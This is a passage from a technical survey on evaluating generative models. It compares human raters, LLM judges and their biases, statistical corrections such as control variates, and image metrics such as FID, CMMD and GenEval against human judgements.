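As answers become too difficult for raters to check, raters accept right and wrong answers at more similar rates, and t − f approaches zero. In the example, the difference shrinks from 39 points to 15, so the team needs more than five times as many ratings to estimate c with the same precision. If t and f are equal, the approval rate contains no information about correctness, however many raters the team hires.

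Measuring t and f requires answers that the team already knows to be right or wrong, such as solutions to problems with a verified result. The team can mix these into every rating round. The answers have to come from the current version of the model, because training can change how convincing its mistakes are.

Translation may be approaching this point. In 2020, professional translators ranked every human translation above every machine translation. In a 2026 study of English-to-Japanese translation by Zouhar and colleagues, professionals gave two AI systems higher average scores than the human translation in all four versions of the test. When raters saw three translations on the screen, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 83.2 and the human translation 81.3. The systems may be better, or the raters may no longer notice the mistakes that remain. The study used 97 passages and one human translation,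 so it can't show which explanation is right.

More time can restore some of the difference between t and f. The passages in the reading experiment averaged about 5,000 tokens, which most people need about 15 minutes to read, but the raters had three minutes. The answer key came from groups of three to five people with no time limit. Lack of time therefore explains part of the raters' apparent lack of ability on those questions, and a developer can fix that part by paying for longer sessions on fewer answers. When even experts cannot check the work in a reasonable time, the developer needs another test of correctness, such as running the code or checking a proof by computer. People can still judge whether an answer is clear and whether they would want to use it.

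## Comparisons of automated judges with human ratings

Teams often use a model judge to grade open-ended answers when human ratings would be too slow or expensive. How closely the judge's ratings match people's depends on the task, how the team builds the judge, and whether the team is comparing two answers or two checkpoints.

### How a team builds a judge

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) was the first systematic study of language models as judges, mainly OpenAI's GPT-4. The judge can compare two answers side by side or score each answer separately, for example out of 10. Side-by-side comparisons can pick up finer differences, but comparing every pair of 20 checkpoints means judging 190 pairs. Separate scoring takes one pass per checkpoint, though the scores are more likely to shift when the team changes the judge.

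The judge's prompt contains the user's question, one or more answers, the criteria for judging them (the rubric) and the verdict's required format. A program then extracts the verdict from the reply. Without a rubric, a judge may apply different standards to different pairs of answers to the same question. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) found that judges became substantially more consistent when they first wrote a rubric for the question and applied it to every pair.

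*How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026) compared ratings from 120 judge designs with the average ratings of 10 to 15 people on about 500 sentences per task. A longer prompt with examples made almost no difference to agreement on sentiment, but improved agreement on toxicity. Judges that used a scale from −3 to 3 overestimated toxicity by an average of 0.31 points after conversion to a seven-point scale, probably because zero suggests "neutral" rather than "moderately toxic". The choice of judge model mattered more than the prompt or the scale.

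For questions with a correct answer, the team can put that answer in the judge's prompt. Zheng and colleagues tested GPT-4 on ten maths questions, each in two orders, and it accepted a wrong answer in 14 of the 20 cases. When it had to solve the problem before grading, it failed in 6 cases, often by repeating a mistake from the answers it was grading. When it solved the problem in a separate session and was then given that solution as a reference, it failed in 3 cases.

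Judges can also favour an answer because of its position. The cautious remedy is to run each comparison twice, with the answers swapped, and count a win only if the same answer wins both times, but this doubles the number of judge calls. A team with many comparisons can randomise the order instead, which leaves the bias in single verdicts but cancels most of it in the win rate.

Asking the same judge repeatedly helps much less than adding human raters, because the judge tends to repeat its errors. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, took majority votes from a small Qwen judge on LLMBar, a set of deliberately misleading comparisons. Accuracy rose only from 46.3 percent with one vote to 48.2 percent with five.

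The last step is to calibrate the judge against human labels. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives an example of a judge that accepts 90 percent of correct answers and 30 percent of wrong ones. A model that is right half the time then scores 60 percent, while one that is right 90 percent of the time scores 84 percent. The weaker model's score is too high and the stronger model's is too low, so a 40-point difference shrinks to 24. If people label a sample of the current model's answers, the team can estimate both acceptance rates and recover the true accuracy with the same correction that applies to human approval rates.

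Another option is to train the judge on human preferences. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) trained judges to predict how preferences divide between two answers. On 900 prompts comparing two versions of Google's Gemma, the trained judges came closer to the win rate from human judgments. The paper used a judge built on a Qwen model for this test because a Gemma judge might have favoured models from its own family.

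### What Zheng and colleagues found

MT-Bench, which Zheng and colleagues introduced in the same paper, has 80 two-part questions on writing, maths, coding and other subjects. Six models answered them, and 58 people, mostly graduate students, compared the answers. With ties left out, GPT-4 agreed with a randomly chosen person 85 percent of the time, while two people agreed with each other 81 percent of the time. This comparison gave model judges credibility, but it covers only about two-thirds of the votes. With ties included, and with GPT-4's inconsistent verdicts counted as ties, the figures for the first part of each question were 66 percent for GPT-4 and a person and 63 percent for two people.

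People who disagreed with GPT-4's verdict were then shown its reasoning. They called the verdict reasonable in 75 percent of cases and were willing to change their own in 34 percent. The reasoning may have included something they had missed, or they may have been easy to persuade.

The same paper documented several biases:

- **Position.** When the judges compared two similar answers from one model in both orders, GPT-4 gave the same verdict 65 percent of the time and Anthropic's Claude v1 only 24 percent. Many of these pairs were nearly equal in quality, which makes the test harsh.
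- **Length.** The researchers padded 23 answers by restating their lists in other words. GPT-3.5 and Claude v1 preferred 21 of the padded answers, and GPT-4 preferred 2.
- **Favouring its own answers.** GPT-4 gave itself a win rate about 10 percentage points higher than people did, and Claude v1 about 25. The researchers had too little data to separate self-preference from an honest difference in taste.

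GPT-4 agreed with people almost every time when one model was much better than the other, but only about 70 percent of the time when the two were close. This is the most important result for a team that tests checkpoints, because successive checkpoints are usually close in quality.

### How well current judges agree with people

Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, collected about 541,000 verdicts from 21 automated judges in March and April 2026. Excluding ties, the judges matched people's choices on MT-Bench 79 to 85 percent of the time, about as often as GPT-4 did in 2023. Newer judges have improved most clearly on JudgeBench, a set of harder pairs in which one answer is objectively correct. The table gives Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement corrected for chance.

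| Judge | MT-Bench (people's preferences) | JudgeBench (correctness) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.45 | 0.31 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.45 | 0.49 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.51 | 0.84 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.49 | 0.88 |

Norman and colleagues attribute the gap between agreement rates above 80 percent and kappas below 0.52 to chance agreement, but that explains only part of it. Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with people 84.9 percent of the time, which would give a kappa of 0.77 at the chance rate of one third that they assume. The rest of the gap probably comes from ties, which the percentages exclude and the kappas apparently include. GPT-4's 66 percent agreement in 2023, which did include ties, converts to a kappa of about 0.49. Judges therefore seem to have stopped improving on MT-Bench because people disagree with one another about so many of the answers.

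A judge's ability to solve a problem limits how well it can tell which answer is correct. In *JudgeBench* (2024), a GPT-4o judge picked the correct answer in 57 percent of pairs, barely better than chance. By 2026, the best judges picked it in more than 95 percent. A judge that cannot solve the problem has little to go on except how convincing the answers look. Developers usually face this problem when they test a new model that is stronger than any available judge.

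A reference answer removes much of this dependence, because the judge only has to compare two answers. Vaugrante and Hagendorff gave ten judge models 600 answers by Gemini 3.1 Pro to very difficult exam questions, along with the verified solutions. The judges were right 96.5 percent of the time. This figure is a little too high, because the researchers treated the judges' consensus as the correct verdict on all but 47 items, so a mistake that nearly all judges shared would count as correct.

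Judges with similar accuracy also made different kinds of mistakes. The share of mistakes that were too lenient differed by up to 56 percentage points between judge models. When judges are wrong on 3.5 percent of answers, a difference that large changes the measured score by about 4 points, enough to hide a typical gain between checkpoints or make one appear where there is none.

Agreement is lower on matters of taste. In *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026), five LLM judges and three people rated the same answers to questions about culture. When they rated the quality of the answers, the correlation between judges and people was 0.42, or 88 percent of the correlation among the people. On two rubrics that were more subjective, it was 58 and 66 percent of the human level. The answers were the same for every rubric, so the difference came from what the raters were asked to judge.

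*When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) found that automated judges of software work also match human ratings less closely than people do. The judges rated summaries of code, descriptions of code changes, and the readability of code. Earlier studies often compared a judge with the median of several people's ratings but compared people with one another individually. This favours the judge, because a median is less erratic than one person's rating. He, Shan and colleagues therefore also compared each person with the median of the others. By this standard, the best judge from each earlier study fell below the human level overall, and Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 were not consistently better.

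In some older results, automated judges appeared to outperform human raters on the items those raters disagreed about most. He et al. reproduced this effect for code summaries using a human in place of the automated judge. When researchers select items because certain raters disagreed about them, any rater outside that group will look good by comparison.

The known biases have weakened, though how much depends on the test. In the study by Norman and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 favoured one position by only 0.4 percentage points, compared with 8.3 for GPT-5.4 and 12.5 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Gemini 2.5 Flash was also among the most repeatable judges, so a team that checked only whether it gave the same verdict twice would have missed its position bias.

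The same study found almost no correlation between an answer's length and its success. Yang, Hou and Yang tested length more directly by adding harmless padding to answers, and found a bias of about 13 percent even in their less biased judges. *Tuning LLM Judge Design Decisions for 1/1000 of the Cost* (2025) found that, in the model family it tested, judges with fewer than 7 billion parameters did no better than always choosing the longer answer.

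### From single answers to rankings

A team choosing between checkpoints needs the judge to get the overall comparison right, and high agreement on single answers does not guarantee this. Suppose two checkpoints each answer the same 1,000 questions:

| | Checkpoint A | Checkpoint B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 600 | 660 |
| Wrong answers that the judge accepts | 60 | 20 |
| Correct answers that the judge rejects | 20 | 60 |
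| Judge's score | 640 | 620 |
| Agreement with the correct verdicts | 92% | 92% |

Checkpoint B is 6 points better than checkpoint A, but the judge scores it 2 points lower. This could happen if B had learned to write terse answers, which the judge scores low, while A's wrong answers were fluent. Testing on more questions would only make the team more confident in choosing A, the worse checkpoint.

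Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) derived the general rule in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*. A judge with agreement r can misstate a model's score by up to 1 − r in either direction, so agreement alone guarantees the right order of two models only if their scores differ by more than 2(1 − r). At 92 percent agreement, that threshold is 16 points. To be sure of a one-point difference, a team would need 99.5 percent agreement on both checkpoints.

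Grading models against a judge's answers can even reverse their ranking. Suppose the judge's answers serve as the key for 100 yes-or-no questions, and 84 of them are right. A model that gets those 84 and 4 others right disagrees with the key only on the 4, so it scores 96. A better model that gets the 84 and 8 others right scores 92. Each additional correct answer lowers the score by a point. Dorner and colleagues produced this reversal on the MMLU knowledge test when they used GPT-4's answers to grade artificially improved versions of Anthropic's Claude. With real models, the order was scrambled but not fully reversed.

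A judge that is often wrong does less harm if its error rates are the same for both checkpoints. If it accepts 70 percent of correct answers and 30 percent of wrong ones from each, it misjudges three in ten answers but still scores A at 54 percent and B at 56.4, which is the right order. However, the difference has shrunk from 6 points to 2.4, so the team needs about six times as many questions to detect it. For ranking checkpoints, it matters most that the judge makes the same kinds of errors on both.

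Direct evidence on rankings is more limited, because each model contributes only one data point. *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?* (2026) found a rank correlation of 0.60 between a judge and people, but with only five models this could easily be chance. Comparing judges with one another requires no human ratings but is less informative. The four judges in *Magis-Bench* (2026), a test of magistrate-level legal work, ranked models in nearly the same order, but they could all share a preference that lawyers do not have.

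The choice of human raters affects the result as much as the choice of judge. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* used 1,600 news summaries by 16 systems, which three experts and five crowdworkers had rated separately. The same judge's scores had a correlation of 0.55 with the experts' ratings and 0.04 with the crowdworkers' ratings. The crowdworkers agreed well with one another, but their ratings depended partly on the article, and which system had written the summary explained only about 1 percent of the variation, no more than chance would produce. For the experts, it explained 27 percent. A team can calculate this percentage for any group of raters before using their ratings to rank its checkpoints.

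### When the judge or the rubric changes

Automated judges are products that companies update and withdraw. Replacing the judge, rubric or scale can change scores even when the outputs stay the same. For example, if the old judge accepts 90 percent of correct answers and 30 percent of wrong ones, and the new judge accepts 85 percent of correct answers and 10 percent of wrong ones, the new judge would be expected to accept fewer of the same outputs.

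| Checkpoint | True accuracy | Old judge | New judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 54% | 40% |
| 2 | 60% | 66% | 55% |
| 3 | 70% | 72% | 62.5% |

A team that switches judges after checkpoint 2 sees the score fall from 66 to 62.5 percent, although the model has improved by 10 points.

To repair the series, the team has the new judge rescore the earlier checkpoints, which gives 40, 55 and 62.5 percent. If the team saved the outputs as well as the scores, it does not have to run the old models again. Subtracting a constant would be inaccurate, because the gap between the two judges in the example narrows from 14 points to 9.5 as the model improves. Rescoring makes the series consistent but doesn't show which judge agrees more closely with people, so people should also rate some of the old outputs.

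A newer or larger judge may not be more accurate. Yang, Hou and Yang made 18 comparisons between a judge and the next larger or newer one in the same family. Accuracy clearly improved in only two, both between a very small Qwen model and a larger one. None of the four successive MiniMax releases in the study was clearly more accurate than the one before it.

Keeping the old judge avoids the break, but the judge may become less suitable as the answers change. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (Singh, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes two requirements for fine-tuned judges. A judge should be future-proof, or able to grade answers from later models, and its replacement should be backward-compatible, or able to grade answers from earlier ones. Rescoring old checkpoints depends on the replacement being backward-compatible.

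### Google's tutoring model

Jurenka, Kunesch and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Responsible Development of Generative AI for Education*, describe developing automatic measures and human ratings together. Google built LearnLM-Tutor by fine-tuning Gemini 1.0 to teach students in conversation. The team held workshops and interviews with students and teachers to develop principles, such as encouraging learners to find solutions themselves, and based both the automatic measures and the human ratings on them.

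The automatic tests used model judges, which the team called critics. Each critic checked for one tutor behaviour, such as revealing the answer or noticing a misconception, and had a set of prompts designed to bring it out. Some critics received information that the tutor lacked, such as the correct solution. Critics could be larger and slower models than the tutor because no student was waiting for their replies.

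At least three educators rated each of the tutor's turns. They decided which of nine teaching moves would have been appropriate and whether the tutor had made them well. In other tests, educators rated whole conversations or compared two side by side.

Automated critics' scores guided the model's development from the first version, M0, to the last, M4, and educators rated the model at the end of each training phase. Jurenka and colleagues call the correlation between the critics' and educators' average scores "surprisingly strong". The correlation is based on five versions that mostly improved over time, and any two measures that rise together will correlate. It is still useful evidence because the team had been optimising for the critics' scores, and the educators' ratings could have stalled or fallen as the critics' scores rose.

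Critics and educators also agreed that LearnLM-Tutor's main advantage over the original Gemini, which had instructions to act as a tutor, was in actively engaging students. In 189 side-by-side comparisons, educators preferred LearnLM-Tutor on four of five questions and had no preference on accuracy.

The educators' ratings also showed possible weaknesses that the critics' average could not. LearnLM-Tutor seemed less encouraging than Gemini and worse at acknowledging what a student had done well, although neither difference was statistically significant. Jurenka and colleagues suspect that their efforts to make the model briefer and less flattering were partly responsible. They also note that empathy and encouragement are hard to define in a critic's prompt.

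Educators rated later versions worse at guiding students to an answer without giving it away too soon, but this apparent regression was deliberate. Users had complained that earlier versions slowed them down with unnecessary questions, so the team trained the model to ask fewer. An automatic score for guidance would have recorded this as a loss, because the rubric could not account for how users had changed the team's view of good teaching.

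The team later relied more on experts. *LearnLM* (December 2024), a follow-up report, describes ideal tutoring as "prohibitively difficult to define" across ages, subjects and cultures. Google therefore trained the model to follow each developer's instructions on how to teach, and compared it with other systems in a three-stage evaluation by experts.

### Combining many judge scores with a few human ratings

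A team can also merge the two sources into one estimate. People rate a random sample of n items, and the judge scores those same items and N more. The estimate is

win rate = H + λ × (J_all − J_sample)

where H is the win rate according to people on the sample, J_sample is the judge's on the same items, and J_all is the judge's on the N further items. The weight λ depends on how closely judge and people agree.

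Suppose people prefer the new checkpoint in 52 percent of 500 comparisons. The judge picks it in 57 percent of the same comparisons but in only 55 percent of 10,000 others, so the 500 comparisons seem to have slightly favoured the new checkpoint. With λ at 0.57, the estimate is 52 + 0.57 × (55 − 57), or 50.9 percent. The judge's general bias toward the new checkpoint cancels out because it affects both of the judge's figures.

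Statisticians call this method control variates, and *Accelerating Unbiased LLM Evaluation via Synthetic Feedback* (2025) applies it to win rates. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) describes a closely related method, prediction-powered inference, which combines a small labelled sample with predictions on a large unlabelled one. The original form of prediction-powered inference sets λ to 1, and a later version, PPI++, adjusts λ to suit the data.

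If ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and people's, and σ² is the variance of one human verdict, the best λ gives

variance = (σ² / n) × (1 − ρ² / (1 + n/N))

Near an even win rate, σ² is 0.25. With 500 human ratings alone, the standard error is √(0.25/500), or 2.2 points. If the automated judge scores 10,000 further items and its scores have a correlation of 0.6 with the human ratings, the factor on the right is 1 − 0.36/1.05, or 0.657. The standard error then falls to 1.8 points. Without the judge, the team would need about 760 human ratings to reach the same standard error.

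More judging adds little beyond that. Even with an unlimited number of judged items, the 500 human ratings would give only as much precision as 781 human ratings alone. A better judge helps more, but correlations are lower than percentages of agreement suggest. If the two models being compared win equally often and there are no ties, a correlation of 0.6 requires 80 percent agreement. In *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026), a model's labels matched people's preferences in 68 percent of comparisons. Under the same conditions, that would mean a correlation of about 0.37, and 500 human ratings would give the precision of at most about 580. That paper trains a classifier to predict where the judge and people will agree. *Accelerating Unbiased LLM Evaluation via Synthetic Feedback* instead suggests fine-tuning the judge on the team's existing human ratings.

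The sample that people rate must be random. Google's manual review of flagged outputs, for example, could not supply such a sample, because outputs that look acceptable never reach the reviewers. The method also corrects the judge only towards the raters' opinions, including their mistakes. Because a judge's bias can differ between models, each checkpoint needs its own human ratings, which in practice limits the method to important checkpoints.

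Dorner and colleagues found a limit on how many human ratings a judge can save. If the judge agrees with the correct verdicts no more often than the model answers correctly, ρ² cannot exceed 0.5. Each human rating then counts as at most 1/(1 − 0.5), or two, so the judge can at most halve the number of human ratings a team needs, however many items the judge scores.

This is because such a judge makes at least as many mistakes as the model. Suppose a model gets 900 of 1,000 answers right, and the judge gives the correct verdict on 900. The most useful such judge would reject all 100 wrong answers and also 100 correct ones, so half of its rejections would be false. Its ρ² would be 0.44, and each human rating would count as 1.8 ratings. With an equally accurate judge that accepted 50 wrong answers and rejected 50 correct ones, each human rating would count as only 1.25.

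Dorner and colleagues tested this on MMLU and MT-Bench. With right-or-wrong verdicts, the gain exceeded a factor of two only when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. In the earlier studies they reviewed, the gain rarely exceeded a factor of 1.5.

The limit does not strictly apply to an even contest between two checkpoints, since a judge can easily agree with people more than 50 percent of the time. But to more than double the value of human ratings, the judge would need over 85 percent agreement, which is hard to reach when the answers are similar. The limit is also higher when judging is easier than answering. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the model, it can multiply the value of human ratings by up to four instead of two. Giving the judge a reference answer is one way to make judging easier. Dorner and colleagues add that the same mathematics applies when a team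 uses crowdworkers in place of experts.

### Rules, judges, crowd raters and experts compared

Automated judges are far cheaper than people. At the list prices Norman and colleagues recorded, judging 10,000 comparisons in both orders would cost between $6 and $200, assuming 2,000 input tokens each time. People earning $16 an hour would cost $8,000 if they took three minutes per comparison. According to the survey *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026), human annotation is also hard to reproduce when testing has to run continuously during post-training. *EuroExec* (2026), which had experts rate models' answers to executives' decision problems, still considers human evaluation the best method for open-ended tasks. But it warns that adding newer models becomes impractical once the original experts are no longer available.

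| | Speed | Cost | Repeatability | Typical blind spots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | Ociepa and colleagues tested checkpoints while training continued | Ettinger and colleagues used 10 to 20 percent of their compute for all evaluation while developing a post-training recipe | Hochlehnert and colleagues found that maths scores varied by several points when a model answered again | Harmon and colleagues found correct answers in a format that the program could miss |
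| Model judges | Norman and colleagues collected 541,000 verdicts in five weeks | Norman and colleagues list prices of $0.15 to $5 per million input tokens | Norman and colleagues found average test-retest reliability of 0.94 on MT-Bench and 0.91 on JudgeBench | Zheng and colleagues found that wrong solutions misled the judge |
| Crowd raters | Bai and colleagues collected about 4,400 comparisons a week | Vaugrante and Hagendorff paid about £10 an hour, with 10 to 15 ratings per sentence | *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* reports a correlation of 0.62 between one crowdworker and the others | Hosking and colleagues found that raters missed factual errors in confident answers |
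| Experts | Zouhar and colleagues' translators took 54 to 78 seconds per passage | Wen and colleagues paid programmers $1 to $9 per program | *EuroExec* expects a new group of experts to give different numbers | Russell and colleagues found that one experienced rater failed to recognise a new model's text |

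## Comparisons of metrics and human ratings for images, video and speech

Generated images are harder to check automatically than answers to maths problems, because many different pictures can satisfy a request for a dog on a beach. Comparing the output with a reference photograph pixel by pixel would penalise a good picture of a different dog. Generated speech has the same problem, because a person can read a sentence aloud well in many ways.

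The training loss is also a poor measure of how the output looks or sounds. In a generative adversarial network (GAN), the leading design of the late 2010s, one network generates images and another, the discriminator, is trained to distinguish them from real ones. The generator's loss depends on how good the discriminator is at that moment, so it can rise while the images improve. A diffusion model, now the standard design, learns to remove noise from images, and its loss is the average error over many noise levels. But the finished image comes from a long series of denoising steps, and an obvious fault such as a sixth finger affects few pixels.

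### The Fréchet Inception Distance

Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues (2017), in *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule*, introduced the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which *CADMA* (2026) still describes as the dominant benchmark in image generation. FID compares a whole collection of generated images with a collection of real ones. A network called Inception-v3, trained to sort photographs into 1,000 classes, converts each image into 2,048 numbers, or features. The calculation then treats each collection's features as a normal distribution and measures the distance between the two distributions:

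FID = ‖μ_r − μ_g‖² + Tr(Σ_r + Σ_g − 2(Σ_r Σ_g)^½)

Here μ_r and μ_g are the average features of the real and generated images, and the first term is the squared distance between them. Σ_r and Σ_g are covariance matrices, which record how much each feature varies and how the features vary together. Tr, the trace, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The second term is zero if the two covariance matrices are the same, and it grows if the generated images vary too little, too much or in the wrong ways. Lower scores are better.

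With a single feature, σ_r and σ_g are standard deviations and the formula becomes

FID = (μ_r − μ_g)² + (σ_r − σ_g)²

Suppose the feature has a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 2 in real images. A generator with a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 2 has an FID of 1. A second generator has the right mean but a standard deviation of only 0.5, perhaps because it keeps producing nearly the same good picture, and its FID is 2.25. A third gives the feature a value of 3 in half its images and 7 in the rest. Its mean is 5 and its standard deviation is 2, so its FID is 0, even though its images are distributed quite differently from the real ones.

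*Rethinking FID* (Jayasumana, Ramalingam and colleagues, 2024) demonstrates this flaw in two dimensions by moving four clusters of points apart without changing their overall mean or covariance. It also applies three statistical tests to the Inception features of 30,000 real photographs, and all three firmly reject a normal distribution.

FID has another blind spot, which is copying. A generator that reproduced its training images would score almost perfectly.

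Heusel and colleagues used FID to monitor training from the start. For one GAN design, they computed it on 50,000 generated images every 1,000 updates, and they stopped training when the best models' FID no longer fell or, in some runs, began to rise. On a collection of celebrity faces, the original training method reached its best FID, 21.4, after 70,000 updates, while their new method reached 12.5 after 225,000. They had first checked that FID rose steadily as they added more blur, noise or black rectangles to real photographs.

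### Sample size

An FID computed from a limited number of images is too high on average. Chong and Forsyth (2019), in *Effectively Unbiased FID and Inception Score and where to find them*, showed that with N generated images

average FID ≈ FID with unlimited images + K/N

where K depends on the generator. Suppose model A has a true FID of 10 and a K of 50,000, and model B has a true FID of 11 and a K of 20,000. With 10,000 images each, A scores 15 and B scores 13, so the worse model appears to be better. With 50,000 images, A scores 11 and B scores 11.4. Chong and Forsyth found such a reversal between two GANs with identical designs that they had trained separately, so a team can't assume that K is the same for all its models.

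Repeating the measurement does not reveal this bias. In Chong and Forsyth's tests, the FIDs of GANs had standard deviations of only about 0.05 points with 50,000 images. They correct for the bias by computing FID at several sample sizes, plotting the scores against 1/N and extending the line to 1/N = 0. Another option is the Kernel Inception Distance (KID), from *Demystifying MMD GANs* (2018), which uses the same Inception features but does not have this bias.

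The number of images needed for FID is also a practical problem for a team that tests checkpoints often. Jayasumana and colleagues needed more than 20,000 images for a reliable FID of Stable Diffusion, a widely used open image generator. At one second per image, that is over five and a half hours of computing per checkpoint. The team must also prepare the images identically every time. *TRIG* (2026) cites work by Parmar, Zhang and Zhu in which resizing and compression changed the score.

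### Three tests against people

In 2023 and 2024, three groups compared FID with human judgement. The generators they tested are now old, but the results matter because researchers still report FID.

Stein, Cresswell and colleagues (2023) ran the largest of these studies in *Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics*. More than 1,000 paid participants viewed images one at a time and judged whether each was real or generated, giving 207,000 responses. The images came from 41 models, each trained on one of four collections: tiny pictures of objects, the varied photographs of ImageNet, bedrooms or faces. The researchers considered a model more realistic the more often people misjudged its images.

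Diffusion models fooled people most often on three of the datasets and did about as well as GANs on faces, but GANs often had better FID scores. Except on the tiny images, no common metric based on Inception features correlated strongly with people's error rates.

FID also rewards variety, which people cannot judge from one image, but a lack of variety does not explain the mismatch between the diffusion models' worse FID scores and their human ratings. Stein and colleagues measured the variety within each ImageNet class and found that a GAN called GigaGAN was further from the variety of real photographs than most of the diffusion models, even though it had a better FID than they did.

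The feature network is a more likely cause. Heat maps showed that in images of faces, the Inception features that most affected the distance usually came from outside the face. When Stein and colleagues replaced Inception with DINOv2, a network trained without labels on a large and diverse set of images, the Fréchet distance agreed much better with human ratings. This is good evidence against Inception but weaker evidence that DINOv2 is the best replacement, because there were nine feature networks to choose from and only 8 to 13 models per collection.

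Podell, English and colleagues (2023), in *SDXL*, reported a similar conflict for Stability AI's new image generator. Users chose their favourite image from four models:

| Model | Share of choices |
|---|---|
| SDXL with an extra refinement stage | 48.44% |
| SDXL | 36.93% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 7.91% |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 6.71% |

SDXL nevertheless had a worse FID than either of the older models. Podell and colleagues computed it from 10,000 images per model, few enough that sample-size bias could have affected the ranking. They considered FID reasonable for models trained on ImageNet, since Inception was trained on the same photographs, but Stein and colleagues found the mismatch there too.

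Muse, a Google image generator, builds a picture in a series of refinement steps. Jayasumana and colleagues compared the full process with a version they had cut short to make its pictures worse. Three raters judged each pair of images for 1,633 prompts, and a majority preferred the full version in 92.5 percent of cases and the shortened one in 6.9 percent. Yet the shortened version had the better (lower) FID, 18.42 against 21.40.

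FID also got worse from step to step as Muse refined its images, and in the last two of Stable Diffusion's 100 steps. In another test, the researchers randomly replaced a fifth of the codes that Muse's decoder turns into an image. This visibly damaged the images but improved the FID from 21.40 to 18.02.

These experiments show that FID can miss gradual improvement, but the improvement occurred while each image was being generated. The researchers did not compare training checkpoints, which may differ in other ways. They also computed FID on one set of prompts and collected human ratings on another. Even so, FID got worse when nine in ten people saw an improvement, which makes it a poor basis for choosing between checkpoints.

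Correcting FID for sample size did not resolve its contradiction with human ratings, and neither did KID, which measures distance differently but also uses Inception features. Stein and colleagues kept the Fréchet distance, changed only the features, and got better agreement. The disagreement therefore seems to come more from the Inception features than from the distance formula.

Jayasumana and colleagues replaced both. Their metric, CMMD, uses features from CLIP, a network trained on 400 million images with captions, and a distance that does not assume a normal distribution:

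CMMD = 1,000 × (average similarity within the real set + average similarity within the generated set − 2 × average similarity between the sets)

If the two sets come from the same distribution, the average within each set matches the average between them, so the result is close to zero. CMMD gave the full version of Muse the better score, 0.721 against 0.951 (lower is better). Its results were also consistent with small samples, which makes it practical to compute during training.

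### FID as a target

For years, developers have tuned image generators to lower their FID, and the best models now have better scores than real photographs. Yang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation*, compared ImageNet's validation photographs with its training photographs and got an FID of 1.68. Many recent generators score about 1.5 or less, although people can still easily tell their images from real ones. A perfect generator should score about the same as a fresh set of real photographs. A much lower score suggests that the developers have fitted the generator to the statistics that FID compares.

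Yang and colleagues used the Fréchet distance as the training loss. This had seemed impractical because a good estimate needs tens of thousands of images, while a training step handles about a thousand. They kept running statistics from recent images and adjusted the model using only the current batch. One generator reached an FID of 0.72. Computing the loss with features from newer networks instead produced better-looking images but worse FIDs.

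A broader check is to divide a generator's distance by the distance for real validation photographs, using the same features, and average this ratio over six feature networks. Real photographs score 1 by definition. The best model trained with the paper's method scored 1.89, so it still had clear room for improvement.

When a generator is trained against a fixed feature network, it can improve its score in that network's features while keeping faults the network does not detect. *AdvFD* (2026) calls this "Fréchet hacking". To counter it, the paper keeps changing the features during training and checks the result with networks that were not used in training. Using separate networks for this check is the same precaution as monitoring a language model with a judge that is separate from the reward.

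A metric can also be less independent when the generator uses the same feature network. *Retrieval-Seeded Diffusion for Semantic Flow Models* (2026) reports CMMD and the DINOv2 distance alongside FID. Its method had the best DINOv2 distance in all nine tests and the best CMMD in eight. The exception was a test whose generator works in a space built on DINOv2 features, and the paper accepts CMMD as the more independent measure there.

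Even with good features, a single number can't separate realism from variety, as *CADMA* points out. Most diffusion models have a guidance setting that makes images follow the prompt more closely but reduces variety. In *What Does Fréchet Distance Measure?* (2026), raising this setting on Stable Diffusion 1.5 improved an automated preference score for individual images but worsened the FID. The higher FID may be partly correct, since variety probably did fall, but it would mislead a team that read it as a loss of quality. Using more sampling steps had the same effect, and in that case the higher FID is harder to justify by a loss of variety.

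### Whether the image matches the prompt

FID does not take the prompt into account, so a generator can score well with images that don't match their prompts, such as a realistic cat when the prompt asked for a dog. The simplest measure of prompt-following is the CLIP score. According to *Tortoise and Hare Guidance* (2025), CLIP converts the image and the prompt into two vectors, or lists of numbers, and the score is their cosine similarity, which is highest when the vectors point in the same direction.

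The CLIP score is a coarse measure. SDXL's score was only slightly higher than those of the models that users had overwhelmingly rejected. Podell and colleagues also describe a generated penguin that should have had a blue hat and red gloves but had a red hat and blue gloves. They suspect the mistake came from the networks that encode the prompts, which are versions of CLIP. If so, a score based on CLIP might miss the same mistake.

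More recent tests check whether an image meets specific requirements in its prompt. GenEval, from 2023, has 553 short prompts. Some name a single object, such as "a dining table", while others also specify how many there should be or what colour. An object detector looks for each object in the generated image, and CLIP identifies the object's colour. At its release, GenEval's results agreed with human judgments on 83 percent of images.

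*GenEval 2* (Kamath, Chang and colleagues, 2025) checked whether this was still true, using 23,226 human judgements of images from eight generators, with three judgements per image. The table gives the share of images that passed for six of the generators, which received the prompts without rewriting.

| Generator | GenEval | People |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 44.8% | 42.5% |
| SDXL | 53.5% | 56.6% |
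| Stable Diffusion 3.5 large | 69.6% | 77.0% |
| Bagel | 78.8% | 87.7% |
| Qwen-Image | 81.4% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 75.4% | 93.1% |

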